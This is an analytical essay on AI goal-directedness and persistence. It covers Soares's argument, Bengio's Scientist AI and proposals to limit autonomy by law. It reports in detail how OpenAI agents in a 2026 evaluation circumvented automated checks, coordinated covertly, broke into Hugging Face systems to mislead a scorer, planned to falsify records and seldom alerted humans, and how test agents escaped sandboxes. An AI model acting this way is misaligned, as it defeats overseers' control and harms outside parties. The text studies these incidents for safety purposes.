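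Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, regards Auto-GPT as more of an agent than ChatGPT but an extremely simplistic one. It takes a goal from the user and has GPT-4 plan and carry out the steps. Human goals, in his view, emerge from a mind's own development and its surroundings, and they change as the person grows. People also accept goals from others, such as passing an exam, because those goals fit in with the rest of their lives, but Auto-GPT has no such life. Goertzel thinks this also affects how well it can pursue a goal, especially in art or science, where a person's reasons for taking on a project shape the work.

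Three years later, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) found much the same gap. This survey concludes that AI systems have no intrinsic drives, and that prompts, predefined objectives and reward functions still determine their behaviour. Methods for finding subgoals exist, but they mostly work within one domain. The survey also lists goal drift and unreliable self-monitoring among the remaining problems. It summarises other people's research and doesn't test the newest models, so its judgements about reliability may already be too pessimistic. Its conclusion about where goals come from is less likely to become outdated, because a system that works longer and more accurately on a user's goal is still pursuing a goal the user set.

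Goertzel and Akinrele et al. describe a lack of self-direction, but a system with no self-direction can still be hard to redirect. If the five-job assistant ran on BabyAGI's prompts and its owner removed the supplier search from the objective, the tasks already on the list would stay there, because the prompt includes an instruction not to remove any. The assistant might keep writing to manufacturers for days. The owner could stop this by editing the list or by deleting that one-sentence instruction from the prompt.

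## OpenAI's long-running model and the Hugging Face incident

BabyAGI's owner could make it less persistent by deleting a sentence from a prompt, but that doesn't work when the persistence comes from training. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model it had trained for very long tasks. In a separate event that month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, but the published investigation doesn't identify it as the model OpenAI described, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

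### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model under monitoring and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed.

In one case, the long-running model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules required participants to publish theirs. The model followed the contest's rules and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that kept it from publishing, a part of the job that earlier models had given up on.

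OpenAI links persistence to unwanted actions because a model that keeps trying has more opportunities to take them. Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt to get past a restriction has an independent 2 percent chance of success. A model that returns to its user after one attempt has a 2 percent chance of getting past the restriction, while a model that makes 100 attempts has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once, even if both have the same goal and are equally good at finding weaknesses.

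The contest case also has a simpler explanation, which is that the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. People had written down the goal of publishing, but they weren't entitled to set it. A second case is harder to excuse. The model was supposed to solve a problem, but it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions instead. When an automated check blocked it, it got past the check in small steps and openly told its user that the steps were meant to do this.

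OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these and made four changes before restoring it:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session, and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company rated the missed actions as low severity and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. These results are OpenAI's assessment of its own work, and a replayed session doesn't always go the same way as the original.

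The change to the model's memory matters most for step 2 of the argument, which treats consistency as a single property. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs got longer. An agent can therefore keep working on its task for days while losing track of the limits it was given. If OpenAI is right that the extra training kept the model aligned for longer, developers can help an agent remember its limits without making it less persistent.

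### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in the other event were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit a specified software weakness. Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the event. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

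Agents went beyond the environment they had permission to use and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 700 took part, or nearly 60 percent of those that had communicated. The share was over 90 percent among the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been in contact with others for at least four hours before the attack.

The incident began with ExploitGym tasks that cannot be solved by the permitted route. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks have this unintended flaw. Agents given such tasks soon found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the work. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. They spent the next days looking for ways to mislead it, and turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

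The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI had not set up such a check. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. The vending-machine agent that tried to report a fee to the FBI also took reasonable steps based on a false belief, but the agents in July were capable enough to do real damage by acting on theirs.

To find out why agents joined, the investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

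| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 percent. These figures are rough. The investigators didn't have time to inspect the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made them, also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, so it may have made the agents look better than they were. The classifications also depend on each agent's chain of thought, the text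 a model writes as it works, which may not show what caused the agent's behaviour.

### Persistence, scoring and restrictions

It takes more than one capability to explain the attack. Persistence explains why the agents were still working. The agent that started the main message board worked for hours and correctly concluded that its task was impossible. In Simon's scheme, discouragement should then have ended the task. Instead, the agent asked others for ideas, and the group's aim gradually shifted from solving the tasks to passing the test.

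The agent assessed itself accurately but still didn't hand the problem to a person. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting anyone, and none that did so. One noted that it had no user to notify. A simple way to report a broken task might have led agents to raise the problem, though nobody has tested this.

Attention to scoring explains why an agent would put effort into attacking Hugging Face. When a task has a solution, solving it is the same as passing the test, so an agent has to choose between the two only when the task is impossible. An agent that already believed its task was impossible had little reason to attack Hugging Face to solve it, but had some reason to do so to pass the test.

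The agents also weighed their tasks against restrictions and usually put the task first. Their instructions limited them to one specified weakness. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised the attack as out of scope, and found none that believed it was part of the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take certain actions. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using the access it had. A third vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data.

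The restrictions therefore had some weight, but not enough to rule out the attack regardless of what the agents hoped to gain. The agents' behavior also bears on Thorstad's doubt that training errors will become catastrophic in systems that understand morality well. The July attack was not a catastrophe in his sense, but the agents rarely stopped because of an ethical problem, even though they could identify one and describe it accurately.

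All three capabilities were present, though unevenly. Many agents ran for several days, but each had only one assigned task, and its other work came from the group. That task had a fixed budget and an end point. Drexler expects such limits to give a system little reason to gather resources for later. In July the limits applied to each agent but not to the group, because agents that were about to finish passed their work to others. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that second agent later directed hundreds of others.

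Some of this closely matches step 3. The agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which wiped their recent memory, and agents apparently began storing copies of their notes on the message board. Nobody had asked them to, and the five-job assistant also kept a spare copy of its notes without being asked.

### Agents that ended their own runs

The agents protected their notes more carefully than their own runs. Some experiments on the scorer required an agent either to finish early or to risk ruining its own task so that others could learn from the result. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, calls them "sacrificial" agents.

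Many volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing, because they had seen the correct answer in a way they thought would disqualify them. One volunteer that still had a very large budget hesitated, since stopping would forfeit any remaining chance. It then agreed, saying, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators couldn't determine how its experiment turned out.

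A simple model shows what such a choice implies. Let *p* be the agent's remaining chance of passing and *s* the value it puts on continuing to run for its own sake, where passing is worth 1. Let *g* be the number of additional passes the experiment would bring the other agents, and *w* the weight the agent gives to one of those compared with its own. It should volunteer if

wg > p + s

If *p* is 0.02 and *g* is 3, an agent that puts no value on running for its own sake volunteers as long as *w* is above about 0.007. If it values running as much as passing, *w* has to be above 0.34. A strong drive to stay on would have made volunteers rare, unless they cared a lot about the others. This evidence is weaker for agents that were about to run out of budget, because they had little running time to lose, so the agent with the large budget is a better example.

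The sacrifices count against self-preservation as a final goal, but they are compatible with Omohundro's argument, in which a machine tries to stay on only because doing so helps it achieve its other goals. Under that argument, a chess machine that could never win another game would have no reason to resist being unplugged.

One agent's refusal to take a risk is just as informative. It had proposed one of these experiments, but as its submission approached, it estimated that its existing answer was more than 90 percent likely to be enough. The experiment would help only in the remaining cases, which it put at under 5 percent, and might carry a risk of more than 20 percent of failing the task. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting. Its run was about to end either way, so it was protecting its score. This is also a clear example of task trade-off, between its own task and the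 group's.

Helping other agents is harder to explain. Agents regularly shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and the investigators didn't notice any agent leaving the shared work to others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have a *w* of zero, and wouldn't help another agent if that meant giving up even a 2 percent chance of passing. Because the helping often wasn't a means to the assigned task, it doesn't fit the definition of an unassigned subgoal. It looks more like a final goal that nobody assigned, which would make it self-direction.

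Training is a more likely source. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI's technical report traces the use of shared messages back to May, when an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed and left a note asking others to upload it. The main model in the attack had trained while an earlier message board was available. If notes like this sometimes helped agents finish their training tasks, training may have rewarded leaving and answering them.

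The investigators can't confirm this. Their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI had also deactivated that model, so they couldn't run it again to test, for example, whether it would keep helping others after its own task was cancelled. Their transcripts cover a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board up to 13 July. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

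### Soares on long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares had argued three years earlier that this kind of persistence is hard to avoid. (Drexler answered his warning about an AI given the task of curing cancer.) *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) defines wanting by behaviour. Whatever its inner workings, a system wants an outcome if it keeps returning to that outcome despite any obstacles it meets. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

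Long tasks in the real world bring surprises, and a system that changes direction after each surprise won't finish them. Soares concludes that succeeding at long tasks is nearly the same thing as wanting. Some preliminary results are consistent with this. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long tasks. Scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-Bench, a set of programming problems. However, adapting to obstacles within a test is only part of what Soares means by wanting.

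He also claims, with less argument, that a system may pursue a different outcome from the one its developers trained it for or asked for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people came to want good meals and warm nights, and later invented birth control. If a system like this has the wrong target, people who try to shut it down are another obstacle to reaching that target.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that the argument uses "want" in two senses. A language model may want something only in that it proposes good strategies when a prompt asks for them. People can control what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't control or test for, and long tasks don't obviously require those.

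Another commenter suggested training an AI on a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work. The AI might learn to do whatever the rater thinks will help, without having the final result as a goal. One reply quoted Soares's earlier point that nobody can write a plan in advance for a large and chaotic world, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. But a person could ask the system for the next good action at each step, much as Karnofsky's users consult a tool.

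The events of 2026 support the first claim more clearly than Christiano's objection suggests. OpenAI's long-running model kept going where earlier models had stopped, and this persistence was part of what made it useful. In the attack, a prompt didn't fully control what the agents pursued. Their instructions permitted one route and warned that any other would fail, and many agents responded by looking for ways to disguise the other routes.

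The attack also fits the second claim, because passing the test was a proxy for solving the task until it became possible to pass without solving it. This is only one case, though, and the agents may simply have applied a habit they learned from scored tasks in training.

One critic had written that current agents were safe from hidden goals as long as their power came from imitating people and from processes that people had designed. The critic said this would no longer hold if their power came mostly from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results. The investigation leaves open how much reinforcement learning contributed to the abilities of the main model in the attack.

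The critics also expected people to be able to read an agent's reasoning. In July, the reasoning was mostly legible, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, even though it had received warnings. According to OpenAI, an alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using a message board, and the staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. This qualifies step 4, since for much of the time the agents were hard to redirect mainly because nobody was trying to redirect them.

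A critical review published with Soares's post accepts the connection between long tasks and wanting but lists three ways to avoid disaster. A system could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override the task. Developers could build its wants so that they don't lead it to act against people in new situations. Or developers could keep people in the loop and not build such systems. OpenAI's retraining of its long-running model is a modest attempt at the first approach. The agent that vetoed the email shows that a want to act with integrity can sometimes override the task, even in a system that is otherwise behaving badly.

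### Over-eager agents or a warning

The milder reading of the attack is that the agents were over-eager to finish their tasks. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's own account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. Fortune added that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating, but the investigators' report, published a month later, contradicts this.

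OpenAI later described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reads the incident much more pessimistically in an essay giving her personal view. She found a large group of agents working on projects that outlasted any one agent's run, some of which were meant to falsify records. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately to steal answers. Six months earlier, the typical case of cheating had been a single agent editing a test so it would pass. Compared with that, she felt the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover.

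She thinks that within six months agents will probably be *capable* of running secretly inside an AI company, outside its control, but she doesn't predict a takeover by then. Newer models might then join the agents, help disable monitoring and take over more of the company's work, until governments and armies also depended on systems the group controlled.

The two readings differ less about what happened in July than about what comes next. Cotra accepts that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and weren't trying very hard to hide from people. But over-eagerness is still not a very reassuring explanation, because a system can do great harm in pursuit of a harmless goal, as with Omohundro's chess machine, whose only goal is to win at chess.

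Her forecast, however, depends on agents having a goal that lasts beyond a test. The July agents had a shared project that outlived individual runs, but its purpose was to pass ExploitGym, and they gave up running time, and sometimes their own chance of passing, to further it. To stay in a company's systems permanently, a group of agents would need a goal that still mattered to them after every test was scored. Helping one another might be such a goal if they had come to pursue it for its own sake, so the unanswered question about training matters a great deal to her case.

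## Scientist AI and proposals to restrict autonomy by rule

OpenAI's agents may have persisted in July because their training rewarded them for results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI, a system trained to explain the world instead of acting on it. The paper's lead author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Like Karnofsky's tool AI, a Scientist AI leaves action to people, but the proposal also covers how the system learns. Other writers would restrict agents by law. In September 2026, OpenAI briefly stopped its most capable models from using tools.

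### Theories and probabilities

A Scientist AI has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories that explain a set of observations. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. Bengio and colleagues compare the world model to the rules of Go, which fit on one page of code, and the inference machine to the large neural network needed to play well. Once the world model has a short description of how things work, it can generate practice examples for the inference machine.

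They describe agency as resting on three pillars: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another). They argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they fear, so removing one would prevent most loss of control. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances and leaves out the goals:

- The system can only output probabilities. Training has one correct value for each question, so a fully trained system could not choose an answer for its effects.
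- Training adjusts the system to fit a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for what happens after someone reads an answer.
- Each question goes to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions, so the system has nowhere to keep a goal.

The guarantee of a single correct probability fails if a question contradicts itself or assumes something impossible, because every probability is then equally valid. Designers therefore have to detect and reject such questions.

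Without memory or tasks of its own, Scientist AI can't run several tasks or weigh them against each other. Bengio and colleagues do want it to learn how far to trust its own outputs, which is close to self-assessment. But it would be judging an answer, not its progress on a task or whether to continue.

### Why are the tomatoes wilting?

Suppose a grower's tomato plants start wilting in every bed at once, and the grower asks whether new soil would cure them. The world model generates three theories and weights each by its simplicity and how well it explains the evidence. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight. The figures are invented.

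| Theory | Length in bits | Weight for simplicity | Chance of wilting in every bed at once | Probability given the wilting | Chance that new soil works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus in the soil | 10 | 8 | 10% | 33% | 90% |
| Salt in the water | 11 | 4 | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Both | 13 | 1 | 40% | 17% | 10% |

The fifth column is the third multiplied by the fourth, scaled to add up to 100 percent. The inference machine then averages the last column, weighted by the probabilities in the fifth, which gives new soil a 37 percent chance of working. Using only the most likely theory would have given 10 percent. Bengio and colleagues consider this kind of overconfidence a safety hazard, because a system could miss a serious danger that only the second most likely theory predicts.

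The grower's notebook also contains the sentence "The fungus is back." A Scientist AI would treat it as a fact that the grower wrote this, but not that the fungus is back. The fungus's return would explain the sentence, but so would the grower's memory of last year's outbreak. An ordinary language model learns what people would say, including when they are mistaken or lying. Bengio and colleagues want a system that can estimate whether a statement is true separately from whether someone would make it.

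### Research without an agent

One purpose of the design is to speed up science, and research usually takes months, several experiments and judgements about when to stop. Bengio and colleagues claim that probabilities are enough to design good experiments. The tomatoes show how this could work. Suppose the grower can send either the soil or the water to a laboratory, and both tests are always right. The expected information from such a test, in bits, is

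−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of a positive result. The soil test has a 50 percent chance of finding fungus, which gives 1 bit. The water test has a 67 percent chance of finding salt, which gives 0.92 bits. The grower should therefore test the soil first. If there is no fungus, only the salt theory remains. If there is, the grower still needs the water test to find out whether salt is also to blame.

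The inference machine only answered questions here, while the grower kept the results, compared the tests and decided whether to continue. A short program could do the grower's part by storing each result, asking the machine about every available test, ordering the most informative one and stopping when a theory reached 95 percent probability. The program would then have memory and self-assessment, and it would also need task trade-off if the same laboratory had to diagnose the grower's cucumbers. Research therefore doesn't require the predictor to have these three capabilities, but someone or something else must then supply them. In Drexler's cancer project, a council and a shared library did so.

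Putting the task ranking and progress checks in a short program makes the rule for continuing easier for people to read than a habit that a model picked up in training. But a rule that maximises information is itself a goal. For example, infecting healthy plants on purpose would be a very informative experiment, and the rule includes no penalty for the harm.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, deal with this by having the predictor also serve as a guardrail, a check on answers and actions before the system releases them. It compares the probability of harm if the system goes ahead, *h*, with the probability if it abstains, *h*₀. The system withholds the answer if

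ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) − ln(*h*₀ / (1 − *h*₀)) > α

where people choose the threshold α. Suppose α is 1 and the probability of harm is 1 percent if the system abstains. An answer that raises it to 2 percent scores 0.70 and passes, while one that raises it to 5 percent scores 1.65 and does not.

### A proof about the predictor

The 2026 paper presents the main result LawZero has published since the original proposal. It makes a mathematical argument about "implicit agency", which is goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified, and does not test a trained system. The concern is that a system trained only to predict might still acquire goals and slant its answers to serve them.

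Bengio and colleagues argue that few possible predictors are dangerous in this way. To cause a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in many answers that fit together. Suppose a disaster requires 20 answers to each be wrong in a particular way, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong in that way. The chance that all 20 are is 1 in 10²⁰. But if all 20 depend on one false belief, the chance could be as high as 10 percent.

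This argument relies on counting possible systems, as Turner and colleagues did when they argued that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objected that training doesn't assign values at random, and the same objection applies here. Bengio and colleagues (2026) anticipate it by requiring that training never select a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Training would then favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Their proof still depends on assumptions about how training behaves.

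It also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or hazards that the data don't reveal. The system also needs a way to sort facts from claims in everything it reads, and the paper lists requirements for this step but doesn't provide a finished method.

### Objections to Scientist AI

An honest prediction can still change the outcome. If the system tells the grower that the plants will probably die, the grower may stop watering them, which would kill them. Sometimes any of several predictions would come true if announced, so the system could choose among them. Bengio and colleagues reply that people can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This removes the system's choice, but the prediction then describes a world in which nobody acted on it. It would be more useful for the grower to ask separately what would happen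 with new soil, with clean water and with neither.

A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by adding a loop like Tallinn's "master" program. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe such a loop. They would use the guardrail to block dangerous questions and answers, but they say technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties.

Customers may want such an agent. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, says this was the biggest practical objection until recently. He says Bengio now believes that the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate code, which people can inspect, would search and use tools, and that the guardrail would withhold answers it rated too risky.

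The scaffold answers the commercial objection by making the system an agent again, but the proof covers only the predictor. If a firm gave such a system the five jobs, the scaffold would supply the goals, the memory and the loop, and the system might well make a spare copy of its notes. The guardrail would probably allow that, because it checks for harm and copying a file does almost none. Checking each action could therefore prevent an attack on another company but still let the system pursue subgoals nobody assigned.

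Wiblin also mentions critics who think the design will be less sound in practice or will arrive too late. Bengio answers that it need not cost more than current methods, that LawZero could build it in stages, and that it might be more capable as well as more honest. The 2025 paper partly supports the critics, since it acknowledges that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

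In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail. This is the weakest version of their proposal, because such a model has already learned from imitation and reward, and the stronger guarantees require training a system from the start. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so his organization, LawZero, would have to keep up with the companies building agents. LawZero started with 30 million dollars, and he hoped that demonstrating the method would persuade others to pay for training at full scale. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments gave it 300 million Canadian dollars for staff and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and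 Germany*.

### Three proposed limits

A law could withhold capabilities from every developer, including those who would never choose a Scientist AI. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes barring developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long horizons, and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. The proposal doesn't rely on safety testing, because a capable agent with a long-term goal may have a reason to deceive its testers. The July attack supports this concern, since the agents spent days trying to mislead an automated scorer. The paper also proposes mandatory reporting and controls on production to detect violations.

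Limiting how far ahead an AI plans would work well for Omohundro's chess machine, which accepted shutdown when it gave little weight to later days. The limit is harder to apply to an assistant like OpenClaw, whose checklist links many short sessions. A regulator who looked only at the model would find a short planning horizon, even though the whole system could pursue a project for a year.

Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor, argues in *At the threshold*, a chapter of his 2025 essay Keep the Future Human, that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as the range of tasks, and intelligence as competence at mental work. Limits on this combination would still allow a highly intelligent system that only designs proteins, or a general assistant that asks before it acts. To apply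 them, a regulator would have to measure all three properties in the system as people use it. This is difficult because, as Feng and colleagues point out, developers can set autonomy separately from capability, so the same model could be within the limits in one product and outside them in another.

Aguirre also writes that self-direction, which he defines as developing and pursuing one's own goals from internal motivation, is "likely to emerge in complex agential systems with abstract goals". He describes it as mostly agency plus originality. He estimates a 40 percent chance that scaling up current methods alone will bring it to human level, a 45 percent chance that this will require combining them with other known methods, and a 15 percent chance that it will require new ones.

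An abstract goal leaves an agent more to decide. If the owner tells the assistant to "help the firm do well", it might decide to open a second shop, look for premises and negotiate a lease. This would take agency and originality, but the shop would still be a means to the firm's success, even if it looked like the assistant's own idea of what is worth doing. To count as self-directed, the assistant would have to keep pursuing the shop for its own sake after the owner withdrew the original instruction. Aguirre's two ingredients explain how a system could find surprising subgoals, but not why a subgoal would become a final goal. That needs another cause, such as training that rewards the subgoal so often that the system comes to pursue it even when it doesn't serve the original goal.

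Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face would permit most agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* divides agents into five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the program prints the model's answer. At the second, the model chooses between two paths, and at the third, it picks a tool and its settings. At the fourth, it decides whether the program continues, which requires self-assessment. Mitchell and her colleagues oppose the fifth level, at which the model writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set.

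"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that people give up more control at each level of agent autonomy, and that an agent free to write and run code could override the control they have left. It finds no clear benefit of full autonomy to offset these risks. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America and people discovered the mistake by comparing warning systems. The incident is good evidence for human checks before an irreversible decision, but weaker evidence about agents, because the computers only gave a false report and would have been tools in Karnofsky's sense.

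The proposal depends on what counts as a limit that people have set. Programming agents routinely write and run code, so a ban on that alone would cover products already in ordinary use. A ban that let agents run code inside a closed environment would spare those products, but it would depend on the environment staying closed, and in July one did not. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable ways to override agents and new methods to verify that they stay within their limits, so they treat detecting violations partly as a research problem.

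| Proposal | What it restricts | What would reveal a violation | How a user could add the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Capable agents with long planning horizons | Developers' reports and records of the resources they use | A timer and a file of notes that link short sessions |
| Aguirre | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Measurements of the whole system in use | A loop that carries out a general model's advice without asking |
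| Mitchell and colleagues | Writing and running code outside set limits | Inspection of the program and its permissions | A command that runs whatever code the model writes |

Parts like these are as easy to write as BabyAGI's loop, so controls on computing resources would not stop anyone from adding them to a model they already had. Aguirre recognises how easy this is, writing that language models "can be made agents via wrappers". The controls can still limit how capable the underlying model is, and a weak model in a loop does little harm, as BabyAGI's weather reports showed. They are therefore most useful before a very capable model exists. After that, regulators would also have to monitor how people run it. *Position* (2025) suggests basing regulation on the sequences of actions agents carry out autonomously. This would cover a wrapped model too, but one long sequence can look like several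 short ones when agents hand unfinished work to each other, as the July agents did.

### OpenAI's 11-day pause

OpenAI withheld tools from its own models for a short time. In September 2026, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, which it defined broadly. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length, which means the pause began on about 20 September. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably by mistake.)

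The pause removed affordances but left the three capabilities largely intact. A model without tools can still rank five jobs in writing or judge whether a plan is working, but it can't carry out the plan. The pause limited the models much as a narrow set of actions kept NASA's Remote Agent harmless, but unlike Remote Agent, the models still knew about computers, networks and the people who supervised them.

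The pause held up reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most capable models for 11 days, but the best evidence of the expense and delay such limits cause comes from the weeks before it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume case by case. It wrote in August that its stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. Monitoring the models added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run them. A company with less money or a closer rival might have found the delays and added expense harder to accept.

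OpenAI used teams of AI agents to find out whether it could safely end the pause. The agents tried to break out of their sandboxes, and some succeeded, moving between systems, reaching the live internet and finding ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated. One flaw involved was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A restriction on an agent can therefore fail because of software that neither the agent's developer nor a regulator controls.

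OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, with no internet access during training. It said that in its tests it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.
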